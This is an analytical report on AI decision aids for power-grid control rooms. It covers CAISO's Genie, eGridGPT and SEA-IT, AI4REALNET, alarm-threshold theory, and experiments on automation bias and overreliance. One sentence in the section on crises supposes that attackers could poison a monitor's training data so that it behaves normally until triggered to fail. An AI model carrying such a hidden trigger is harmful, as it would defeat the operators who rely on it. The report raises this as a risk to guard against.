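The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, is using AI to help check requests for maintenance outages. Companies have to submit a request before they take a line or power station out of service, and two outages that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the project by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, compares the checking to airport security, where staff must verify every entry because a single error can have serious consequences.

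CAISO's tool, Genie, was built by the software company OATI and consists of several language-model agents, each with a narrow task. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one agent that reads the free-text notes in a request, looks for terms from CAISO's dictionary and flags possible discrepancies. Another searches for past outages with similar equipment and locations, and others compile a nightly report. Staff can also ask questions in a chat window. The software retrieves relevant procedures and records, then the language model writes an answer that cites them so a reviewer can look up the source.

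The developers divided the work among agents partly because language models make things up. If one agent only extracts keywords, engineers can compare its output with the original text, which is much easier than finding an error in a long report. OATI met more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked and created artificial test cases. Operators were testing four agents individually by July 2025.

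CAISO's own documents describe Genie as a pilot whose suggestions are only advisory. CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called it a pilot at the end of that year in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. The report that Genie has gone into live use comes from its supplier, OATI. Khuhro (2026), a senior vice-president at OATI, describes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* a conference panel in Montreal where Gopinathan presented the work for CAISO.

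According to Khuhro, CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Staff need around 40 hours in total to review each day's outages. Every night, Genie now analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. One agent also checks critical outages continuously and raises an alert if changing conditions make them a concern, so Genie monitors risk as well as helping with office work.

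The 40 hours and the eight minutes measure different things, because the eight minutes are computing time and people still have to review the requests afterward. If the 40 hours cover the 700 or so new requests, reviewers were already spending only about three and a half minutes on each. Khuhro doesn't say how long reviewers take now or how many faulty requests get past them, which would be more useful to know.

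Latitude Media reported that CAISO's first measure of success would be the time operators spend reviewing outages. Time is easy to measure, but it could fall either because Genie is a good tool or because reviewers have stopped looking closely at requests it hasn't flagged. Less careful review would do no harm on most nights, until Genie missed a dangerous combination and the reviewer missed it too.

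The panel in Montreal discussed how to test for events that a model misses, and proposed comparing the AI with conventional methods, validating it separately for each use and area, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. The comparison and separate validation are good ideas. But people are a second line of defence only if they check the requests that Genie passed as well as those it flagged, and part of Genie's appeal is that it gives them less to read.

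At the same panel, Vikas Singhvi of EPRI, a US electricity research institute, distinguished using AI to automate reports and studies from using it to support decisions, and said that people who confuse the two are often disappointed. Most of the results Khuhro gives for Genie are for report writing and looking things up. Those tasks are a reasonable place to start, since a false flag wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but the results are little evidence of how well such a tool would work in an emergency.

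### eGridGPT and SEA-IT

Choi and colleagues want language models to help with those emergency decisions, and developed eGridGPT at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The main idea is to test the model's suggestions in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that uses the latest data, before the operator relies on them.

Suppose an operator asks how to relieve an overloaded line. The language model takes the question along with live data from the grid and drafts some remedies. The digital twin simulates them, and the system shows the operator only the workable ones. The operator can then add a complication, such as a breakdown in communications, and have the system simulate the remedies again. Another filter removes any that could cause serious disruption, for example by disconnecting a critical line. The operator chooses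 from what remains. Choi and colleagues leave this choice to a person because the software is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

The laboratory plans to train the model on general power engineering, then on grid standards and procedures, and finally on each utility's own records. It uses open models such as Llama 3 that can run on the utility's premises, because security rules restrict what may leave the network. It also plans to test the model on the certification exam that human operators take. That would be a reasonable check of the model's knowledge, but each candidate takes the exam alone, so it wouldn't measure how well the model works with an operator.

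Simulation is a good defence against invented remedies. If a language model suggests rerouting power through a line that can't carry it, the power-flow calculation will show the overload. At the Montreal panel, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that language models invent types of data that do not exist and sometimes ignore instructions. Anderson's agents therefore use a similar design, calling on conventional power-flow software for the calculations.

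However, the simulation cannot correct a false picture of the grid. The language model and the digital twin both use the control room's data, so if those data show an open switch as closed, a remedy may pass the simulation and still fail on the real grid. Anderson warned that stale data could lead to invalid answers and possibly cascading failures. Operators have been misled in this way without any AI, as in the 2003 North American blackout, when they did not know that their alarm software had stopped working. The filters may also wrongly reject a good remedy, and the operator may never learn that it was an option.

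The published test of eGridGPT was about matching equipment between two models of the grid. Utilities keep one model for real-time operation and another for planning, and the same equipment often has different names in the two. Matching them normally takes staff several weeks. Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, did it within minutes. The researchers then simulated a grid event with the converted planning model, and the power flow and frequency were very close to those from the real-time model. Quick matching would be useful to planners, but the test did not involve advice to operators, and a check on one event could miss wrong matches elsewhere in the grid.

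The laboratory has since built SEA-IT, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool, to deal with floods of alarms. In an example in Kroposki's slides, an operator notices an event and has the tool check the alarms and run simulations. The tool reports that measurements have stopped arriving and prompts the operator to decide whether to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines, with a prompt about recalculating the power flows, and then a falling frequency, with a prompt about changing the output of power stations. Finally, it warns that demand will probably rise within two hours and that an energy emergency is possible, and it identifies the NERC procedure that applies.

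The operator answers each question with yes or no, which corresponds to level 5 on the automation scale described earlier. This is quick, but it treats a harmless recalculation the same way as a change to the output of power stations, which affects the whole grid. An operator who has just approved two harmless steps may approve the third without much thought. The order of the steps also matters. If measurements are missing, the overloads may be estimates based on old data, so the operator ought to find out whether they are real before changing the output of power stations. A better interface might deliberately slow down the riskier approval and show the age of the data beside it.

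In June 2026, Choi presented a SEA-IT dashboard running on a local AI model (*Control Room of the Future*, 2026). Choi's slides also describe obstacles to wider use. Utilities' data are confidential, so there is little to train on, and AI may never have trained on the extreme cases that matter most. Choi also points out that the grid follows physical laws, not probabilities, and asks how AI would fit into a profession that certifies its operators. Before its operators could sensibly rely on SEA-IT, a utility would need to see how it performs in a real flood of alarms, including which alarms it ranks low.

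### AI4REALNET

The European project AI4REALNET is developing AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. When a line, track or piece of airspace becomes unavailable, control room staff in all three fields must quickly find another route without causing trouble elsewhere. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. According to *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, the partners include TenneT and RTE, the French transmission operator.

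The researchers are studying three arrangements: people keep full control and the AI assists them, people and AI learn from each other, or the AI runs the network itself. The researchers develop and test the software in simulators, one for each type of network. Many AI agents learn by trial and error in these simulators, while others learn by imitating good decisions.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the EU's summary of the project's second reporting period, describes an evaluation protocol with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. In some tests, a separate program imitates a cyberattack or equipment failure, and the researchers measure how well the AI recovers. Other indicators measure people's workload, their trust in the AI and its long-term effects on them. This comes much closer to evaluating the human-machine team than a back-test of the software alone. An average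 across the 62 indicators still wouldn't mean much, because good scores on most of them could hide a bad score on the one that matters in a crisis.

The project has also developed a way to predict when one of its AI agents is about to fail. This could be valuable because operators need warning to take over in time. But the predictor will sometimes miss a failure. Operators who depend on its warnings may watch the agent less closely, and a missed warning would then do more damage than having no predictor.

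The EU summary covers the year to September 2025 and gives no results from trials with operators. In slides from February 2026, Bessa planned to combine the software components at RTE that April, with further releases up to March 2027. The project also funded both TenneT studies, which involved working operators but were small. Neither study exposed operators to the attacks and failures in the project's own protocol.

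### Crises outside the training data

According to Kroposki, demand during the Texas cold spell of February 2021 reached 69 gigawatts, above the 67 expected for even an extreme winter peak. A monitor might handle an overshoot of two gigawatts, but it is harder to prepare one for a crisis in which several failures happen together and make each other worse.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI will keep failing in such crises however advanced it becomes. AI systems handle uncertainty that they can represent statistically, such as the normal variation in wind power. But some crises involve risks that nobody has recognised or even imagined, and cause and effect may become clear only afterwards. An AI system that has no adequate rules for the conditions it faces may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

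Infrastructure is especially exposed because its parts depend on each other, so small faults can spread. They often escalate in electricity and communications systems. If a blackout takes down the communications network, for example, the control room may lose the measurements it needs to restore power. An AI failure in one system could spread in the same way. Attackers might also tamper with a monitor's training data so that the monitor works normally until they trigger it to fail.

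This argument is persuasive for detectors that learn from past records, but it applies less well to physical simulations. The laws that govern power flows still hold in an unprecedented storm, so eGridGPT's digital twin might give correct answers even if its language model had been trained on nothing similar. The twin would need accurate data, which may be scarce during such a storm. The paper's argument is based on earlier literature, not on tests of monitors in a crisis, so it does not show how often they would fail or how much warning they might give before failing.

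Nor does it follow that people should simply take over. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress and information overload make human judgement worse in a crisis as well. People are better at interpreting an unfamiliar situation and weighing what matters most, such as whether a hospital or a water plant should get power first. The paper therefore adds two oversight modes to the familiar human in the loop and human on the loop, and matches each of the four to a kind of task:

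| Mode | The person's role | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Takes no routine part; designers build in limits and fallbacks | Balancing loads within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervises and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Must approve an action before it happens | Restoring service or reconfiguring a network |
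| Human in command | Sets the goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Large failures, cyberattacks and disaster recovery |

Sharma and Pursiainen focus mainly on robots, including those that inspect water systems and pipelines. Crawling robots, drones and underwater vehicles can look for damage in pipes, tunnels and dams that are dangerous for people to enter. However, the robots' sensors wear out, visibility is often poor, and the robots can lose contact or miss hidden defects. Sharma and Pursiainen would have a person supervise routine inspections, but require approval for any decision that affects safety or interrupts service. A robot could therefore report a crack in a water main by itself, but an engineer would decide whether to shut the main off.

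Robotic pipe inspection is easier for humans to oversee than a grid emergency. Many cracks grow slowly, so the engineer may have time to send another robot or dig up the pipe before deciding. A false alarm then leads to an extra inspection instead of a blackout. Missed defects are the bigger worry, because an engineer has no reason to recheck a pipe that the robot has passed as sound.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes as conditions change, or to use several at once. They want people to be able to observe the AI, interrupt it and take control in time, and they recommend training on simulators. But they don't explain how anyone would know when to switch. The monitor may not detect that a routine fault has become a crisis, because the crisis is unlike anything in its training data. Operators may miss it too, because they are out of practice for the reasons Bainbridge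 gave.

The design by Koster and colleagues offers a partial solution. After the operator adopts a plan, the tool keeps testing it against new forecasts and raises an alert when conditions pass the plan's limits. This gives the operator a clear signal to reconsider the plan, even if the tool cannot identify what has gone wrong. It would work only for dangers that appear in the forecasts, so a failure that also cut off the data could still surprise the operator, with no alert from the tool.

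## Theory: rare dangers, alarm thresholds and shared errors

The BIS researchers did not set an alarm threshold for their forecast, but a control room needs one so that operators know when to drop other work and look. Choosing the threshold is difficult when the danger is rare, and a monitor that scores well by itself can leave its users worse off than they would be without it.

### Signal and noise

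Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, treats every moment as either dangerous (a signal) or safe (noise). The monitor gives each moment a score. Dangerous moments tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap, so wherever the alarm threshold is set, some safe moments will score above it and some dangerous ones below.

The theory distinguishes how good a detector is from where its owner sets the threshold, as Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explain in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. The quality of the detector, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, then

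d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share of the bell curve into standard deviations. A monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.64 + 2.33, or about 4, which is very good. Moving the threshold leaves d′ the same and only exchanges one kind of error for the other. If the owner of this monitor raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the miss rate would rise to about 19%. Reducing one error without increasing the other takes a better detector.

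### Four dangers in 8,760 hours

Suppose this monitor checks a power grid every hour, which makes 8,760 checks a year, and that four of those hours are truly dangerous. With a 5% miss rate it catches 3.8 of the four on average. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the 8,756 safe hours, or about 88 times. Its precision, the share of alarms that point to a real danger, is therefore 3.8 out of 91.4, or about 4%. In general, if p is the share of moments that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate:

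precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Catching all four dangers would raise the precision only to 4.4%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 30% if the miss rate stayed at 5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could give only one false alarm in about 2,300 safe hours.

People who overlook how rare the danger is commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the same reasoning to software that looks for hackers. A small office network might produce a million log records a day, of which an attacker has affected about 20. Even if the software catches every attack, it needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of attacks, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters far more. If it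 rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the software catches every attack.

These rates apply to each check, so a monitor that checks more often has more chances to be wrong. The grid monitor would produce over 5,000 false alarms a year if it checked every minute and the checks were independent. In practice, a false alarm would often last several minutes, so operators would get fewer but longer ones. A buyer still needs to know how often a monitor checks to interpret a 1% false-alarm rate.

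An alarm with 4% precision is still useful. The chance of danger in any given hour is 1 in 2,190, but it rises to 1 in 24 after an alarm and falls to about 1 in 43,000 when there is no alarm. An operator who dismisses every alarm will usually be right, but will be ignoring strong evidence.

### Where to set the threshold

A monitor's owner can derive the best threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let p now be the probability that this particular hour is dangerous. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if the hour is safe. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm should sound when silence would cost more, which is when

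p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs $10,000 in staff time and a missed danger costs $990,000. The alarm threshold is then a 1% probability of danger, so an alarm can be worth sounding even when it is probably false. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version of the rule and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

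With these costs, the grid monitor's threshold is too low. An hour that only just sets off the alarm has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, below the required 1%. The monitor's precision is higher, at 4%, because it is an average over all alarms, including some very strong ones. If the owner raised the threshold until an hour that only just set off the alarm had a 1% chance of being dangerous, false alarms would fall from 88 to about 25 a year, while the miss rate would rise from 5% to about 11%. The expected cost of errors would fall from $1.07 million to $0.70 million a year.

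The threshold depends heavily on C_miss, which is hard to estimate for a disaster that has rarely happened. If a missed danger cost ten times as much, the threshold would be about 0.1%, and the owner would have to accept many more false alarms.

### When people stop answering

The rule assumes that somebody acts on the alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) starts with the fable to examine what happens to weather warnings when people don't act on them. If six villagers each spend an hour running to help the boy, they lose $60 of work at $10 an hour. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his cries might then be false. In the story, the villagers stopped responding when about two thirds of his cries had been false.

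If the villagers ignored a fixed share of warnings at random, the boy should keep the same threshold, because every warning would lose the same proportion of its value. This no longer holds if false alarms make the villagers less likely to respond to later warnings, because a weak warning can then reduce the response to a strong one.

Suppose the grid operators answer only half of their alarms because so many are false. The team then responds to 1.9 of the year's four dangers. With the threshold that gives a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the monitor catches fewer dangers (3.2), but the team responds to more of them (3.1) if operators answer 95% of those alarms.

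In the simplest model that Roulston and Smith tried, the best threshold for taking a cheap precaution was 58%, but the cost rule would have put it near zero. The UK's weather service used a threshold close to 58%, at 60%, for early warnings of severe weather. In a more flexible model, where precautions cost 1% of the possible loss, the best threshold could be about 30%, and using it cut costs by more than half.

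Those savings came in cases where the forecaster could often be confident. When confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold saved less than 5%, because users acted only on near-certain warnings and the forecaster could hardly ever give one. Monitors of financial crises and large blackouts probably face similar conditions, so their owners can't expect a higher threshold to solve the problem. Roulston and Smith also assumed, rather than measured, how people respond to false alarms. Driving studies disagree about that response, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*.

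### How often the team misses

A danger can get past the team in two ways. The monitor may miss it and the person may fail to notice it independently, or the monitor may raise the alarm and the person may dismiss it. Let m be the monitor's miss rate, d the chance that the person catches a danger the monitor missed, and r the chance that the person dismisses a true alarm. Then

team's miss rate = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)r

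This is a version of a formula from Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, which concerns radiologists who look for breast cancer with software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. With a monitor that misses 5% of dangers, and an expert who misses 20% when working alone, it gives:

| Arrangement | d | r | Dangers missed |
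|---|---|---|---|
| The expert checks independently and acts on every true alarm | 0.8 | 0 | 1% |
| The expert seldom checks and dismisses some true alarms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14% |
| The expert seldom checks and dismisses many true alarms | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33% |
| The expert has no monitor | – | – | 20% |

The same monitor can therefore cut the expert's misses to a twentieth of their original number or increase them by two thirds. When d is 0.1, the team does worse than the unaided expert if r exceeds about 16%. With four dangers a year, the worst team in the table would miss about 13 in a decade, while the unaided expert would miss 8.

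A better monitor would help that team only a little. Even with a monitor that never missed a danger, the team would miss 30% of dangers, because the person would still dismiss that share of true alarms. As Strigini and colleagues point out, the team's miss rate can't fall below r unless the person's behaviour changes.

Dismissing a true alarm can be expensive. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and two senior managers resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) question whether people should always have to resign in such cases, since many warning systems produce a lot of false alarms. They propose judging a decision by what the person knew at the time, including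 how reliable the system was. That seems fair to the person, but it means that a bank whose alarms are mostly false bears some of the blame when somebody dismisses a true one.

The formula leaves out false alarms. A team could reduce r to zero by treating every alarm as real, but with the grid monitor that would mean 88 needless interventions a year. The operator can't tell in advance which alarms are true, so low precision tends to raise r.

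### Two linked detectors

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats the operator as a second detector. The alarm and the operator each receive noisy information about a factory, aircraft or power plant, and their information is partly correlated. When the alarm sounds, the operator may examine the data, decide whether the alarm is right and then act.

Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, because their combined performance depends heavily on how the operator monitors. They argued that taking the operator's workload into account could bring large gains. An operator who can investigate a dozen weak alarms in a quiet shift may have time for only two while restoring power after a storm.

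Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a pair of detectors could gain from working together. If safe and dangerous cases were equally common and both kinds of error equally serious, a detector with a d′ of 1 would be right about 69% of the time. An expert and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1, and have independent information, can reach a combined d′ of about 1.3, which makes them right about 74% of the time. When one is much better than the other, the weaker one adds very little. With the expert's d′ still at 1, the pair reaches 1.08 if the alarm's d′ is 0.5, and 2.06 if it is 2. Some of the potential gain is lost because the alarm reports only yes or no. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 could reach 1.41 if the alarm passed on its full score, which is a reason to show operators a probability as well as an alarm.

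To get these gains, the expert has to give the alarm the right weight. An alarm should lower the amount of further evidence the expert needs before acting, and silence should raise it, by amounts that depend on how good the alarm is. An expert who adjusts too much ends up copying the alarm, and one who adjusts too little gets little or no benefit from it. Copying an alarm that is much worse than the expert makes the expert worse, while overruling one that is much better makes the team worse than the alarm alone. The risk is smallest when the expert and the alarm are about equally good, which is also when the pair has most to gain.

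### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting because the alarm has sounded, and reliance means taking no action because it is silent. Reliance is therefore narrower than "overreliance", which covers following a monitor's false alarms as well as its misses. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) connects Meyer's terms to the two errors of automation bias. Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors. In the team formula, a high r means too little compliance with true alarms, while a low d may indicate too much reliance.

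Both terms describe what people do, which is easier to measure than how much they trust the machine. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measures them by comparing how readily people act when they have no system, when the system raises an alarm, and when it gives an all-clear.

Compliance and reliance should also respond to different faults in the monitor, with false alarms a reason to comply less and misses a reason to rely less. With the grid monitor, an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 95 (0.95 / 0.01), while silence divides them by about 20 (0.99 / 0.05). If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%, an alarm would multiply the odds by only 19, but silence would still divide them by 19. If instead the miss rate rose from 5% to 20%, an alarm would still multiply the odds by 80, but silence would divide them by only 5.

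People may not separate the two so neatly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest ways an alarm system could make people miss more dangers even if they aren't complacent. Radiologists spend time working out why the software marked a harmless spot, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. False alarms can therefore lower d as well as raise r. The software may also change what radiologists consider suspicious. A radiologist who would once have called a patient back over a borderline spot may now wait to see whether the software marks it, and do nothing if it doesn't.

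### Errors that person and monitor share

In the table's best case, the expert catches 80% of the dangers that the monitor misses, the same share as when working alone. This requires the expert's and the monitor's errors to be independent, which they often aren't, because some dangers are hard for both to detect.

Suppose that 90% of dangers are easy to spot and 10% are hard. The monitor misses 1% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones, while the expert misses 12% and 92%. Their overall miss rates are still 5% and 20%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same danger 1% of the time. Instead, the chance is

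(0.9 × 0.01 × 0.12) + (0.1 × 0.41 × 0.92) = 3.9%

The value of d has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.22, even though the expert checks as carefully as before and the monitor has not influenced them. In the extreme case, where the expert misses everything the monitor misses, the team misses at least the 5% of dangers that the monitor would miss alone.

Strigini and colleagues express the difference as a covariance, which measures whether the expert and the machine tend to fail on the same cases:

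chance that both miss = (machine's miss rate × expert's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both the monitor and the experts. It can be negative when the monitor is good at cases that experts find difficult, and the pair then does better than it would if their errors were independent. A monitor with a worse average score could therefore be the better choice if it catches the dangers that experts overlook.

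Improvements to a monitor should be judged the same way. In an invented but realistic example, Strigini and colleagues assume that 90% of cancers are easy to find and that the radiologist and software together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth reduces the team's miss rate only to 18.7%, because radiologists usually find those cancers without help. Doing the same for difficult cases reduces it to 17.1%. The second change removes fewer of the software's misses but helps the team about eight times as much.

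Grid operators and their monitors are likely to share errors because they depend on the same meters and state estimator, as do eGridGPT's language model and digital twin. Financial supervisors have the same problem when they check a market forecast against the prices that went into it. Adding a second monitor helps little if it uses the same data. Phoning the substation is slower but provides a more independent check.

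### What the models leave out

The formulas treat m, d and r as fixed numbers, but a change in one may change the others. Suppose engineers cut a monitor's miss rate from 5% of dangers to 2%, and the operator is so impressed that they mostly stop checking, which lowers d from 0.8 to 0.1. Even if the operator acts on every true alarm, the team's miss rate rises from 1% to 1.8%. For this reason, Strigini and colleagues accept that their model is a good guide only to small changes.

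People may also behave differently in a trial than at work. Trials of cancer software include a far higher share of cancers than normal screening, where the share is less than 1%, and people may search differently when they expect to find something. Measuring d in normal use is very slow because it requires dangers that the monitor missed, and the grid monitor would miss only one every five years.

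Meyer and Kuchar assume that events are independent over time, but a storm can cause dozens of related alarms in an hour. They also assume that the operator and the organisation want the same thing. But bank staff who review fraud alerts also worry about their reputation and their supervisor's trust, as Douer and Meyer note, and this may affect whether they act on an alert. The harm an action causes can also change from hour to hour, since disconnecting a line is worse on a freezing evening than on a mild night.

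Real conditions can be partly safe and partly dangerous. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, describe standard signal detection theory as sorting the world into two categories that do not overlap. But a grid that is losing spare capacity over an afternoon belongs partly to both, and a bank may be weak for years before it fails.

A monitor can be useful in ways that detection scores don't measure. Meyer and Kuchar mention that it may help people keep track of what a system is doing, or save them effort even if they detect no more dangers than before. It may also add work. The models don't cover whether the operator can find the cause of an alarm or choose a good remedy in time.

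## Controlled experiments on overreliance

The formula for a team's misses includes how often people catch a danger the monitor has missed and how often they dismiss a true alarm. Both rates are hard to measure at work, but in a laboratory researchers can make an aid fail as often as they like and count how many people notice. Psychologists began doing this with simulated flying in the early 1990s, and others have since used medical images, a chemical plant and advice from language models.

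### The founding studies

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in whenever the system missed a malfunction. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, while those whose system varied caught roughly four fifths.

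When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability varied. They had missed failures before because their attention was on the other tasks. This is a problem for control rooms, where operators nearly always have other tasks and everyone wants a monitor that performs the same every day.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the ordinary instruments were always right. When the computer failed to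 report a problem, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. The missed responses were omission errors. Students with the computer also made commission errors, following its advice about 65% of the time when it contradicted the instruments.

In the team formula, the aid lowered d, the chance of catching what the monitor misses, from 0.97 to 0.59. Despite this large drop, people could still miss fewer dangers with a monitor than without one. If a monitor missed 5% of dangers and its user caught 59% of those and acted on every true alarm, the pair would miss about 2% of all dangers, compared with 3% for the unaided students. The pair would do worse only if the monitor missed more than about 7%, although commission errors would also count against the pair.

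Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. This threshold is a useful rule of thumb for tasks in which faults are common, but it means little when they are rare, because a monitor that never raises an alarm can still be right nearly all the time.

### Expertise, teams and accountability

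It is no great surprise that students trusted a computer too much in a task they had only just learned. But radiologists have done much the same with mammograms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with a suggested category for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

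| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey had similarly found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate complacency.

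Control rooms often rely on a second person to catch mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another study by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had not reported and to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, showed 17 people a drone's view of a virtual landscape and gave them about two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target. The colour of a marker showed an AI's opinion. People were right 87% to 90% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 61.1% if the AI gave its opinion after a delay, and to 50.2%, about chance, if it gave its opinion at once.

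The researchers then simulated groups by combining the individual answers. Groups of eight completely overcame the slow AI's wrong cues, but with the fast AI they were right only 74% of the time, because members tended to make the same mistakes. The fast AI was also less accurate, so speed may not be the whole explanation. The simulated groups couldn't discuss their answers, and a real crew might have corrected some errors by doing so. Still, a second operator who looks at the same alarm is a much weaker check than one who has looked at the raw readings.

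The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft with electronic displays in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other information, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check, so the study doesn't show that a bank or grid company would reduce errors by making its staff feel responsible.

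When they explained their decisions, the same pilots often remembered seeing evidence that had never been there. An operator who followed a false alarm may therefore sincerely report having confirmed it.

### When the pair beats either one alone

Most of these experiments test whether people do worse when an aid is wrong. An organisation choosing a monitor also needs to know whether a person and the AI together do better overall than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

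They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A g of −0.5 means the pair scored half a standard deviation worse than whatever it was compared with.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 |
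| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The result depended heavily on which partner was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people used an AI that was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the pair was 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people's accuracy rose from 81% alone to 90% with the AI, so the pair beat both partners. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

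This fits Meyer and Kuchar's calculations fairly well, though the average loss may be slightly exaggerated. If the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a given experiment has probably been a bit lucky, so the pair is compared with a score that is a little too high.

The −0.54 is the most worrying figure for a risk monitor. As monitors improve, more of them will outperform their users on ordinary cases, and an owner who looked only at average accuracy would then remove the person. But average accuracy on ordinary cases is very weak evidence of how a monitor will handle unusual ones, which are the main reason to keep an expert. In more than 95% of the systems tested, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their results were better on average (g = +0.22),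 but three experiments are far too few to be conclusive.

### Advice from language models

The experiments in that analysis ended in mid-2023, before there was much research on advice from language models. Doctors have since become the professionals researchers test most often. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors took part, with an hour for up to six cases. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

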